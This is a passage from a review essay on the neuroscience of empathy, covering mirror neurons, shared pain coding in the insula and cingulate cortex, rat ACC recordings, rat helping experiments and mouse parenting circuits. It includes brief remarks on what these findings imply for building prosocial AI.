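Experiments that disrupt the brain give better evidence. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses through the skull, and repeated pulses can briefly interfere with the cortex underneath. *Neuroanatomical substrates of action perception and understanding* (Urgesi, Candidi and Avenanti, 2014) reviews studies in which pulses over the inferior frontal cortex, a mirror area, made people worse at telling hand grips apart, judging a box's weight from watching someone lift it, and detecting whether the lifter was faking the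 weight. The last result may reflect poorer perception rather than poorer mentalizing, because anyone who misperceives the lift will also misjudge the lifter's intention.

Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, designed a test to separate identifying an action from identifying the intention behind it. They showed 36 people pictures of mimed hand actions and asked them to judge whether an accompanying phrase fitted. Each phrase described either the movement, such as "to turn", or its purpose, such as "to open". Participants took 885 milliseconds on average when they received pulses over the left inferior frontal cortex, compared with 788 when the pulses went to a control site at the top of the head. The pulses had no clear effect on similar judgments about household appliances.

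Judgments about movement and purpose slowed by about the same amount. The people whose judgments of movement were most impaired also had the most trouble judging purpose, as one would expect if the brain has to identify a movement before inferring its purpose. Thompson and colleagues then scanned 37 people doing a similar task. None of the 21 mirror regions they examined responded more to questions about purpose than to questions about movement, while several areas that respond during mentalizing did. However, the statistical evidence that mirror regions don't respond more to purpose was only weak to moderate, and still pictures of mimed actions leave out most of what people normally use to guess intentions.

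Heyes and Caroline Catmur reach the same conclusion from a wider range of studies in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* They find that mirror areas help people distinguish features of an action, such as the type of grip, but don't help them infer what someone intends. Strong evidence supports one early claim, that these areas help people copy body movements. Studies have failed to confirm that faulty mirror neurons cause autism.

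Defenders answer that a movement can reveal its purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mirror Neurons* describes evidence that intentions affect the fine details of how people move. Some monkey cells also fire more when a grasp leads to eating than when it leads to putting the food somewhere else. Press and colleagues suggest that mirror areas could also help by testing guesses about intentions. The observer guesses an intention from the setting, such as a nearby taxi, and the observer's motor system predicts the movement that should follow. If the prediction is wrong, the observer revises the guess. On either account, mirror areas provide evidence about intentions but don't have to identify them alone.

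### Evidence from damaged brains

Hickok's main argument, published in 2009, is that if people use the same mechanism to produce actions and to understand them, damage to it should impair both abilities. He collected studies of people with damage to the brain areas that produce speech and found that they could still understand speech. In his view, this refutes any strong version of the mirror theory for speech.

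Heyes and Catmur find compelling evidence for a weaker claim, that the motor system helps people tell speech sounds apart when there is background noise. It is unclear whether mirror neurons are responsible.

The results for actions are more mixed. Urgesi and colleagues combined 11 studies of 361 patients and found that those with damage to inferior frontal, inferior parietal or temporal cortex tended to do poorly on tests of perceiving and understanding actions. The first two regions contain mirror areas. But Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) studied patients' ability to use tools and recognize tool use, and found that most of the areas these abilities depend on lie outside the supposed mirror regions. So damage to mirror areas can make actions harder to recognize, but people can also recognize them in other ways.

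### Responding to both without a common code

A cell can respond both to one's own action and to someone else's without representing them in the same way. Suppose a cell fires most when a monkey twists a knob but also fires when the monkey watches someone lift one. It would pass a loose test for a mirror neuron, but another part of the brain that had learned to interpret its firing as "twist" would mistake the lift for a twist. A common code is a pattern of neural activity that the same rule can decode for one's own state and another's. Spillover requires a common code because the reward model learns from one's own experiences and then applies the same weights to other people's.

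*Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* reports that single mirror neurons in macaque premotor cortex rarely encode observed and executed actions in the same way, though they do so more often than chance would produce. Many of these cells may also be responding to simple visual stimuli, since De Schrijver, Decramer and Janssen (2024) found in *Simple visual stimuli are sufficient to drive responses* that most of them also fired when an abstract shape moved towards an object.

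Neural activity during grasping and during watching someone else grasp matches better across groups of neurons than in single cells. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain’s mirror neurons*, describes recordings of 433 premotor neurons in two macaques. Of these, 285 responded both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched a person do so. Individual cells rarely behaved the same way in both cases, but the patterns across the whole population partly overlapped and followed the speed of the movement and the position of the wrist and fingers.

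A statistical model trained on neural activity recorded while the monkey watched movements could predict the monkey's own movements, but a model trained on activity during the monkey's own movements was worse at predicting the movements it saw. Spillover would have to go from self to other, which is the weaker direction. This is only a hint that spillover may be weak, because the recordings concern hand movements, not value.

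Direct recordings from people are rare. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues reported that some single neurons in surgical patients responded both when the patients grasped objects or made facial expressions and when they watched others do so. The electrodes were in medial frontal and temporal areas, not in the human counterpart of the area where Gallese and Rizzolatti had worked.

Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, recorded single neurons and small clusters of neurons in two people with paralysed limbs. The electrodes were in the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule, an area towards the top and back of the brain. The participants either tried to lift, slide or rotate something or watched a hand do it. Of the neurons and clusters in motor cortex that responded at all, only 12% responded in both conditions. In the parietal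 area 35% did, and many of these represented the action in the same way in both.

Bougou and colleagues then told a participant to intend one action while the screen showed a different one. The parietal neurons represented the action on the screen only when it mattered for the task. If shared coding of feelings worked the same way, a person or an AI could stop representing someone's distress whenever it was irrelevant to the current goal. Any safety plan that relied on such coding would then have a serious weakness.

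### Turning a mirror into its opposite

Researchers also disagree about where mirror neurons come from. Early work often implied that evolution had built them in. Heyes and her collaborators think they form by association, as in Learned Matching. When a baby watches its own hand close, the sight of a closing hand becomes linked to the command that closes it.

If association creates the link, unusual experience should be able to reverse it. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*. A single magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes the hand muscles twitch. In most people, the muscle that moves the little finger twitches more strongly while they watch a little finger move, and likewise for the index finger. The researchers selected the 16 people out of 44 who showed this effect most clearly. Half of them practised moving the index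 finger when they saw a little finger move, and the little finger when they saw an index finger move, for 864 trials. A day later their mirror response had reversed, so that watching a little finger move now strengthened the twitch in the index finger muscle. The other half practised matching movements, and their response didn't change.

Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues, in *Through the looking glass* (2008), tested the same idea with hands and feet. Ten people lifted a hand when they saw a hand lift and a foot when they saw a foot lift. Another ten did the opposite. Both groups trained for about 45 minutes a day over three days, and had a brain scan the next day while they only watched the movements. Premotor and parietal mirror areas on both sides of the brain responded more to the sight of hands than of feet in the group with matching training, while the same areas all responded more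 to feet in the group with mismatched training.

Both groups had seen and made the same movements equally often, so the difference must come from how the training paired the movements they saw with the ones they made. But nobody scanned the participants before training, so the reversal is a difference between groups and not a measured change in the same people.

People can develop mirror-like responses even to things that aren't actions. *fMRI Evidence of ‘Mirror’ Responses to Geometric Shapes* (Press, Catmur and colleagues, 2012) found such responses to shapes after people had practised pairing them with hand movements. Heyes told BrainFacts, in *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, that mirror neurons are very easy to make, and that it is equally easy to stop them from acting as mirrors.

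Hickok used the finger experiment to argue that mirror neurons are not the basis of action understanding. If they were, people with reversed responses should confuse the two fingers, and presumably they didn't. Press and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked. They also argued that a learned link could still help people understand actions, even if it didn't evolve for that purpose.

Like the adult experiments on empathy, these experiments show only that people can relearn a link. Bonini and colleagues accept that experience tunes mirror responses, but suspect that genes guide their development. They cite a genetic variant in monkeys that goes with a lack of medial frontal neurons responding to others' actions, although the variant doesn't impair learning by association. Nobody has recorded single mirror neurons early enough in life to settle whether genes guide their development,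 and Bonini and colleagues doubt that any experiment will settle it definitively.

The experiments suggest that a brain-like architecture alone wouldn't guarantee mirroring in an AI, because the same brain areas produced matching or mismatched responses depending on what people had practised. An engineer who copied those areas would still have to give the system experience of regularly seeing actions similar to its own as it performed them. A robot that could see its own arm would get plenty of this experience, but a program with no body might get none.

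The results also bear on Byrnes's claim that experience would remove spillover. Fewer than a thousand trials overrode a link that participants had been strengthening all their lives, even though the little finger they saw still looked far more like their own little finger than like their index finger. But the participants had to practise the opposite response. Someone who watches a friend get burned only finds that their own hand doesn't hurt, which may teach them much less.

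### Shared actions and the wish to help

Shared coding of actions helps an observer predict what someone is about to do, which is as useful for competing as for helping. A boxer who sees an opponent's shoulder drop may recognize the punch partly because he has thrown it so often himself, and he uses this knowledge to duck and hit back. The mouse cells that respond to fighting are an even clearer example, since the observer shares the fighter's aggression.

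Shared coding also does not necessarily make an animal copy the action it sees. Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues (2013), in *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, recorded 132 neurons that carry commands out of the motor cortex in two macaques. While the monkey watched a person grip something, 65 of them responded, and 27 of those fired less or fell silent. The monkey's own muscles stayed still. Bonini and colleagues likewise say that responses to others' emotions can make an observer's feelings match theirs or diverge from them.

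Any capable system that acts and watches others act in similar ways could therefore learn to represent both with some of the same parts, even if it cared about nobody. Whether it wanted to help would depend on what it valued. A code for grasping has no fixed value, because grasping is good when it gets food and bad when the pan is hot. Pain is almost always bad, so a shared code for pain might affect what an observer wants in a way that a shared code for grasping could not.

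## Shared responses to pain in the insula and cingulate cortex

The best-known evidence for a shared response to pain comes from an experiment that Tania Singer's group described in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). Sixteen couples took part, according to HealthDay. Each woman lay in an fMRI scanner while her partner sat next to it. Electrodes on their right hands delivered brief painful or painless stimulation. The researchers compared each woman's brain activity when she was in pain with her activity when a signal indicated that her partner was.

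The anterior insula on both sides, the front of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), and parts of the brainstem and cerebellum responded in both cases. The posterior insula, an area further back in the ACC, and the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and where on the body it occurs, responded only to her own pain. Singer's group concluded that empathy involves the part of the pain network that makes pain unpleasant, but not the part that registers its sensory details. The insula and ACC also responded more strongly in women who scored higher for empathy. A signal was enough to produce the response, so the women can't simply have been copying a pained expression.

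Later experiments have mostly confirmed the overlap. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020) combined 39 experiments in which 1,112 people saw others in pain, and compared them with 180 experiments in which people were in pain themselves. The anterior insula and the cingulate area responded to both. Of the 39 experiments on others' pain, 34 contributed to the response in and around the left anterior insula, and 23 to the response in the cingulate area. The posterior insula and somatosensory cortex again responded more to people's own pain.

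Fallon and colleagues also found overlap in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. They included only experiments that showed pain in pictures, animations or videos, which may explain why their overlap was wider than Singer's. They warn that two experiences can activate the same area without the brain representing them the same way.

### Selectivity and a common code

The insula and ACC respond to many things besides pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo et al., 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which these areas were among the most frequently active across all kinds of tasks. Parts of the ACC that supposedly encode pain can respond even in people born unable to feel it. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (Timmers, Park et al., 2018) notes that a similar network responds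 when people empathize with feelings other than pain.

Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, describe two tests that a shared response should pass before anyone treats it as a signal of another's pain. First, the response should be selective, because a cell that fires just as much at a spider or a slammed door as at a burn can't indicate that someone is in pain. Second, the brain should use a common code for another's pain and the observer's own, so that a computer program trained to read the strength of another's pain from the observer's brain activity can also read the strength of the observer's own pain without further training.

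For the question of motivation, it doesn't much matter whether a common code is for pain or for unpleasantness in general. In the hot-pan example, spillover would still work if the features shared by the two burns represented only unpleasantness. It wouldn't work if they represented only a need to pay attention, because people also pay attention to good news.

### Reading pain from patterns of brain activity

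Researchers use ordinary fMRI analysis to test whether an area becomes more active, and pattern analysis to look for finer differences. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, and a program learns which combination of activity across them goes with pain. Researchers then test the program on scans that weren't used to train it.

Krishnan and colleagues used this method and found no common code. In their main experiment, 28 people received painful heat at three temperatures on the forearm or foot. They also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries were happening to them, and rated the pain. The researchers tested a brain activity pattern that had tracked people's own pain in earlier work. It distinguished the hottest stimulus from the mildest in every participant, but it distinguished the most painful pictures from the least painful in only 32%, which was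 no better than guessing.

The researchers built a second pattern from the responses to the pictures. It ranked the pictures correctly in every participant but ranked the heat correctly in only 64%, which could easily have been chance. It relied mostly on areas involved in mentalizing, such as the temporoparietal junction. Krishnan and colleagues concluded that people represent others' pain mainly by thinking about it, and that the overlap in earlier experiments reflected something other than shared pain.

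Krishnan and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of only the parts of the insula and ACC that had responded to both kinds of pain. Programs trained there on one kind of pain were right about the other less than 54% of the time. But even programs trained on others' pain detected it with only 71% accuracy in the insula and 57% in the ACC. Because the signal was so weak to begin with, the failure to transfer between the two kinds of pain is weak evidence against a common code. The researchers acknowledge that their method wasn't the most sensitive for finding shared patterns.

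Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016) reached a different result in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*. They gave 19 women painful shocks, disgusting tastes and unfair offers of money, with the shocks and tastes adjusted to be equally unpleasant. On other trials, each woman saw the same things happen to another woman she had befriended, who was secretly working with the researchers. In the left anterior insula and the cingulate area, a program trained to recognize a woman's own pain could also recognize her response to the other woman's pain.

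The same program could also recognize disgust and unfairness. These areas therefore seem to have a common code for self and other that isn't selective for pain. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues think it most likely represents unpleasantness, as spillover would require. They couldn't rule out that it represents arousal or importance, because they didn't include exciting pleasant events. The right anterior insula responded to all the unpleasant events but gave no clear evidence of a code shared between self and other.

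The common code was also weak. Some of the statistically reliable scores were only about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means guessing, which is about 54% correct for a program with no bias towards either answer.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, used a much larger group and found stronger transfer. Their 238 participants looked at pictures of injured limbs and pained faces, and at similar pictures without pain. The researchers trained a program to tell from brain scans which kind of picture a participant was viewing, then tested it on scans of other people who had received painful heat. It distinguished high heat from low heat with 94% accuracy, but was only 59% accurate at telling scans of people viewing upsetting pictures without pain from scans of people viewing neutral ones.

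This suggests a common code that is at least partly selective for pain. The middle insula did nearly as well by itself, with 88% accuracy for heat and no reliable response to the upsetting pictures. But Zhou and colleagues trained their program on others' pain and tested it on people's own, and spillover has to go the other way, from self to other. A program trained on the upsetting pictures could also recognize injured limbs with 70% accuracy, which shows some overlap with general unpleasantness.

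### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the tasks explain some of the disagreement. Krishnan's participants deliberately imagined each injury and rated it, which probably required more mentalizing than Zhou's passive viewing. All of Krishnan's pictures showed painful injuries, so the program was used to grade their severity, whereas Zhou's was used only to distinguish pain from no pain. The two studies' patterns for others' pain were almost uncorrelated across the brain (0.04).

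People also differ in how they respond to others' pain, and up to a quarter say they feel some pain in their own bodies when they see someone else hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied the own-pain pattern used by Krishnan's group to scans of people looking at pictures. The pattern correctly picked out the painful pictures in 45 of the 57 people who report feeling others' pain (79%), compared with 25 of the 43 who don't (58%).

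That transfer is in the direction spillover requires, and it was clearest in people who say they share the feeling. They typically rate the pain they feel for others at only about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. In further scans of 71 students whom the researchers hadn't sorted this way, the own-pain pattern didn't distinguish painful from painless pictures. So a study of ordinary volunteers could easily miss a common code that is strong in only some of them.

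In a follow-up, *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) gave real shocks to 64 people, some of whom feel others' pain, while scanning their brains. An arrow showed whether the next shock would go to the participant or the experimenter, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed its strength. The experimenter never received a shock, but most participants tended to believe she did. A program trained to detect the participants' own pain from their brain activity could also detect the experimenter's supposed pain better than chance in the cingulate area on both sides and in the right insula. A program trained on the experimenter's supposed pain could detect the participants' own pain in every region they tested.

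The same lightning bolts appeared for both people, so part of what transferred could be the response to a threatening symbol. The researchers also trained a program on the experimenter's trials alone, and it couldn't tell pain from no pain on other experimenter trials.

Their clearest finding was that programs could tell from every region whether the shock was meant for the participant or the experimenter. The programs were less accurate for people who feel others' pain, but could still separate the two cases. Byrnes's argument against spillover relies on this kind of difference between self and other.

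Together, these studies suggest that the brain has some shared code for one's own pain and other people's, but that this code is weak, partly reflects general unpleasantness, and is stronger in some people than in others.

### Dulling pain and losing the insula

Scans can't show whether the shared response contributes to anyone's feelings. A better test is to change a person's own pain and see whether their empathy changes too. Li and colleagues (2025) discuss an experiment that did this with a placebo, a treatment that relieves pain only because people expect it to. The placebo reduced people's own pain and their empathy for someone else's, and the brain areas associated with empathy became less active. When the researchers gave a drug that blocks the brain's opioid system, which helps produce placebo relief, the effect on empathy disappeared as well.

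This is good evidence that the two responses depend on some of the same chemistry. It doesn't show that they use the same cells, since opioids act in many parts of the brain. The researchers asked participants how painful the stimulus was for the other person and how unpleasant they found it themselves, but neither question measured whether they wanted to help. A later analysis found that participants' own discomfort depended on how much pain they thought the other person was in. So the placebo may have changed their judgement of the other person's pain as well as their feelings about it.

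People born unable to feel pain provide another test, because they have no pain of their own to generalize from. Li and colleagues report that these people greatly underestimate others' pain when there are no emotional cues. Their empathy-related brain areas also respond less than other people's when they see someone hurt. Millidge and Heyes would both expect this, since they think responses to others' feelings develop out of one's own. But these people underestimate pain most when emotional cues are missing, which suggests that people can recognize pain they have never felt from a cry or a grimace.

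Evidence from brain damage is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite studies that link damage in particular regions to poorer empathy for pain. But *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding* describes a man who lost the insula on both sides of his brain and still felt pain, pleasure, sadness and hunger, and still showed caring and compassion. The researchers who studied him suggested that basic feelings arise mainly in structures below the cortex, and that the insula connects them with memory, language and decisions.

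If they are right, an intact insula isn't necessary for prosocial motivation, at least in an adult. The case fits Byrnes's view that the crucial circuits lie in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But it is only one case, and the man might have learned to care about people while his insula was intact.

*The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes single-cell recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex of neurological patients that showed responses to both the patients' own pain and other people's. According to Carrillo and colleagues, this evidence comes from a single neuron in one patient.

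### Recording from the rat's ACC

Carrillo and colleagues recorded from many more cells by using rats, which have a region similar in structure and connections to the human ACC. They implanted electrodes in 17 rats. Each of these observers watched from a platform as another rat received electric shocks to its feet. As a control, the researchers sent the shock to a grid beside the other rat, where it caused no pain.

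In separate sessions, the researchers tested the observer rat alone. To test its own pain, they heated its paw or tail with a laser until it flinched. They used a laser because a shock would have interfered with the electrical recordings. To test its own fear, they played a tone that it had previously heard together with shocks.

The researchers could follow 84 cells through all the sessions, and 73 of these became more active in at least one session. Of those, 59 responded more when the other rat received a shock than in the control condition. The table shows how these 59 cells responded to the observer's own experiences.

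| Response to the observer's own experiences | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Pain from the laser only | 25 |
| The feared tone only | 11 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 20 |

Of the 59 cells, 39 (66%) responded both to another rat's shock and to something unpleasant that happened to the observer. These are mirror neurons in the broad sense. Most of them responded to pain but not to fear, so they also passed a limited test of selectivity. A noise common to both conditions doesn't explain the shared response, because the other rats squeaked and jumped when shocked, but the observers didn't squeak in that way when the laser burned them.

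The test of selectivity has some gaps. The laser caused pain immediately, while the tone only warned of it, so the cells may have been responding to urgency rather than pain. Carrillo and colleagues played the tone a day after the other sessions, and some cells could have drifted away from the electrodes overnight. They also didn't test an equally striking but painless event. They describe the result as only a first step towards showing that the cells are selective for pain.

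Cells with different preferences lay close together. An fMRI scan would blend their signals, which could make selective cells look unselective. When Carrillo and colleagues pooled activity from all the cells within about 0.2 millimetres of an electrode, 12% of the recording sites responded to all three events, compared with 4% of single cells. The overall difference between the pooled and single-cell results just missed statistical significance, so blending may only partly explain why human scans look unselective.

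### Which way the code transfers

Carrillo and colleagues then tested whether the cells encoded the other rat's pain and the observer's own pain in the same way. They trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from the activity of 69 cells. Without further training, the program could also estimate the intensity of the laser on the observer's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between its estimates and the true levels. When they trained it on the laser and tested it on the other rat's shocks, the correlation was only 0.13, no better than chance.

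The failure is in the direction that spillover needs. Recordings from the monkey premotor cortex had the same asymmetry.

But the way the program learns may exaggerate the failure. It searched for the smallest set of cells that was sufficient for its task. When trained on the laser, it selected four cells, which carried no information about the other rat. In the earlier example with ten features, ordinary reward learning changed the weight of every active feature, including the shared ones. A brain that learned this way would give some weight to mirror cells even if other cells signalled its own pain more clearly. When Carrillo and colleagues gave their program only the 11 cells that responded reliably to both events, it worked in both directions, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.60. The rat's ACC therefore contains a common code that a reward model could use for spillover, but nobody has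 shown that a reward model does use it.

The recordings are also weak evidence that the response to others' pain fades. Activity in the ACC was weaker during the last five times the observer saw another rat shocked than during the first five, while the response to its own pain didn't decline. Byrnes would predict this. But animals also get used to almost any repeated sight or sound, so the decline doesn't have to come from a correction in the value of another's pain.

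### What the observers had learned

Carrillo and colleagues had given all the observer rats shocks two or three weeks before the main experiment, because earlier work had shown that rats need this experience to freeze reliably when they see another rat shocked. Freezing is a defensive reaction that makes a rodent harder for predators to notice.

Carrillo and colleagues' explanation resembles Heyes's Learned Matching hypothesis. When a rat is shocked, it hears itself squeak and jump while it is in pain. They propose that the sounds and the pain become linked, so another rat's squeak can later activate the cells for pain. The laser causes pain but doesn't make rats squeak, so they predict that experience of the laser would do less than experience of shocks to make these cells respond to another rat's squeaks.

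Testing that prediction could help distinguish Learned Matching from Millidge's account, on which a rat might generalize from any pain of its own, provided that its world model already represents the other rat's state as similar. If experiencing the laser worked as well as experiencing shocks, the sounds would matter less than Carrillo and colleagues think. If it had no effect, the response would look more like a learned reaction to squeaks than a general tendency to treat others' pain as one's own.

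### What happens when the ACC is silent

To test whether the ACC affects behaviour, Carrillo and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the ACC of six rats. Eight others received salt water. The rats with a silenced ACC froze less when they saw another rat shocked, but they froze as much as the others when they heard the feared tone. The drug therefore hadn't simply made them calmer or unable to freeze.

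This is stronger evidence than any of the human scans, because it shows that emotional contagion depends on the area. The drug also silenced the cells around the mirror cells, so contagion may not depend on the mirror cells themselves.

During the recordings, the observers froze unusually little when they saw another rat shocked, probably because the researchers had let them get used to a setting very unlike the one where they had received their own shocks. Their ACC still responded strongly, so an animal can register another's pain without acting afraid. The recordings alone can't show what, if anything, the animal wants to do about that pain.

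### Contagion, avoidance and concern

A rat that freezes at another rat's distress does nothing to help that animal. Keysers and Gazzola (2023) argue in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* that emotional contagion persisted in evolution mainly because it protects the observer. When another animal has already met a threat, catching its fear is safer than waiting to meet the threat. In simulations, pairs of animals that shared fear defended themselves more appropriately than either would have alone.

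The behaviour of observers supports this. They may hide or escape if they can, instead of staying near the animal in distress. In one experiment, researchers used light to reactivate neurons that had responded to another animal's shocks, and the observer behaved defensively even though it was now alone. Animals also react to the alarm calls of other species, which they have no reason to look after.

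Another explanation is that contagion evolved so that parents would respond to their young, and later extended to other companions. Evidence for this is that contagion is stronger between sibling mice, and that oxytocin, a hormone involved in parental care, increases it. But rats also catch fear from strangers, which self-protection explains more easily. Both explanations could be true, because a response that warns an animal of danger could also draw a mother's attention to an injured pup.

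Rats sometimes act in ways that spare others. In his essay, Millidge mentioned rats that refuse to pull a food lever if doing so shocks another rat. The refusal is prosocial behaviour, and the rat gives up food by refusing. However, a frightened rat may freeze and stop pulling levers altogether. Offering two levers that both give food, only one of which shocks the other rat, can rule this out, because a frozen rat wouldn't pull either. Even a rat that switches levers might only want the squeaking to stop, since the squeaks could be unpleasant in themselves or remind the rat of its own shocks.

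None of the experiments on the insula and ACC separates that motive from concern for the other rat. Carrillo and colleagues note that cells for one's own pain could produce contagion without the observer understanding that the pain belongs to someone else. Keysers and Gazzola describe evidence that rodents can tell whose emotional state has changed. When they meet two companions and only one is in an altered state, they approach that one, though this doesn't show that they want it to feel better.

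An experimenter could test whether the observer is doing more than avoiding its own distress by giving it an easy escape. Suppose a rat can stop another's shocks by giving up some food, or can keep the food and move to a quiet chamber where it can't see, hear or smell the other rat. If it only wants relief, it should keep the food and leave. If it gives up the food instead, even after learning that the chamber is safe, avoidance becomes a much poorer explanation. The experimenter could then silence only the mirror cells in its ACC to test whether the shared response to pain contributes to that choice.

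## What turns another's distress into helping

Researchers study the motive for helping with tasks in which one animal can help another. *Why help others?* recounts experiments from the 1960s in which rats could press a bar to relieve a rat that was hanging from a harness or receiving shocks. The best-known task today comes from Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*. They shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube and let its cagemate roam outside. The free rat could open the tube's door only by tipping it over with some force.

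Nobody trained the rats to open the door or rewarded them with food. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open it reliably. They took about a week to learn, and by the end most opened it within minutes. Only 5 of 40 rats learned when the tube was empty or held a toy. Twelve of those 40 had a free cagemate behind a screen, so being near a rat they couldn't reach was rarely enough to make them open the door.

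In another version, the free rat found two tubes, one with its cagemate inside and one with five chocolate chips. It opened both at about the same speed, and in about half of the trials the cagemate got some of the chocolate. *Animal empathy reconsidered* adapts this into a story about a hungry rat that frees its companion first and then shares the food, but the rats in the experiment showed no preference for freeing the cagemate first. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught rats to open the door before the test. The rats opened it more often when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty, and most often when it held food.

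### Company, relief or concern

Opening the door also gave the free rat a companion to play with, so Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the tube to release the trapped rat into a separate compartment. Nine rats kept freeing their cagemates for weeks, and they stopped opening the tube when it was empty. But all nine had already spent 12 days learning that opening the door gave them company.

Critics ran the separated version first, and their rats didn't learn to free the trapped rat. Once the trapped rats were used to the tube, they often went back into it, so they may not have found it very unpleasant. In a later experiment, 19 rats could enter an empty room, a room with a loose rat, or a room with a trapped rat. Entering the trapped rat's room released it. They chose the room with the loose rat most often. This is weaker evidence against concern, because the rats in the rooms weren't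 their cagemates, and an animal can prefer calm company and still have some wish to help.

The free rat might also want to end its own distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", but their experiments couldn't separate the two. Other researchers ran something close to the easy-escape test suggested earlier, and found that rats that could leave the arena helped less often and more slowly. Relieving their own distress seems to be part of the motive, although the arena was bright and the rats may simply have preferred to be elsewhere.

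Drug experiments give more direct evidence that the free rat's own feelings matter. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016), rats given midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, freed their cagemates less than untreated rats did. They still opened the door for chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too sleepy or clumsy to open it. A second drug, which blocks some of the body's stress responses but doesn't enter the brain, didn't affect helping. But midazolam may also reduce oxytocin signalling, and the chocolate test can't rule that out as the reason the rats helped less.

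The researchers measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in rats that had watched a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes without being able to free it. The rats with the largest rise later helped least. A rat may need to feel some of the other's alarm before it will act, but too much alarm seems to make it less likely to help, as personal distress does in people.

### Keeping the rats apart

*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the separated version from the first day, so the rats never learned that opening the door brings company. Five of eight freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger from an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second group of 56 males and females, 31 became helpers, again with no clear difference between cagemates and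 strangers.

This is a good answer to the critics' point about the order of the tests. The rats could still sniff each other through small holes in the partition, but the freed rat usually ended up further away than before, so company is unlikely to be the reward. Relief could still be the reward, since opening the door also moved a distressed animal further away, as Ruzal and colleagues acknowledge.

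The help for strangers was unexpected. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* reports that in the standard test, rats free members of a strain only if they have lived with one of them, even when the strain is their own. Ruzal and colleagues suggest that the partition makes a stranger less threatening. If so, the rats in the standard test may have been willing to help strangers but afraid to let them out, and living with a strain may do more to remove that fear than to make rats willing to help.

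Groups of eight are too small to show that rats help strangers and cagemates equally. Rats that freed cagemates also became faster and more consistent over the 12 days, while those that freed strangers did not.

### Parenting cells that drive comforting

A motive to relieve others' distress could come from parental care, which mammals needed long before they had any reason to comfort other adults. The best evidence for this so far is a 2026 study in *Nature* by Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues. It examined the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a part of the hypothalamus that drives parental behaviour.

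According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. General sociability didn't explain the link. Recordings showed that some neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) became active when a mouse met a stressed adult.

These results are only correlations. To find out whether the parenting cells contribute to comforting, the researchers labelled the neurons that became active while a mouse interacted with pups. They later silenced those neurons while the mouse was with a stressed adult, and it comforted the adult less.

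In a talk abstract, the study's first author, Sun, adds that grooming other adults and caring for pups use groups of MPOA cells that only partly overlap, but that each behaviour also depends on cells from the other's group. The MPOA therefore seems to handle care for pups and adults in partly separate ways, rather than through a single "care" signal.

The researchers also traced fibres from the MPOA to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), which contains many dopamine cells. They could increase or decrease both parenting and comforting by raising or lowering activity in this pathway. Both behaviours released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and Sun reports that both require this release.

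Other work supports the parenting half of the account. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) identifies MPOA fibres to the VTA that respond to prolactin, a hormone involved in milk production, and that become active when mothers interact with pups. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* (Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues, 2022) links part of the same area to tolerance of infants in marmosets, which are small monkeys. So the area's role in parenting probably isn't limited to rodents, though its role in comforting adults might be.

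The study fits Byrnes's proposal better than simple spillover because this pathway runs from the hypothalamus to the dopamine system. A mouse's drive to look after pups isn't learned from its own injuries, so the motive to comfort adults has at least one source besides that learning.

But some form of spillover could explain how a circuit for pups came to respond to adults. A stressed adult may share some smells, sounds or movements with a pup in need, so a predictor that had learned to respond to pups might respond to stressed adults too. Evolution could also have widened the circuit's inborn triggers. Testing mice that had never met a pup would help to separate these explanations. If stressed adults activated the same cells in those mice, the response could not have been learned from pups.

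The dopamine result also doesn't show what the mouse finds rewarding. UCLA Health takes it to suggest that helping is intrinsically rewarding. That may be true, but a mouse could also enjoy grooming a stressed companion without caring whether the companion feels better.

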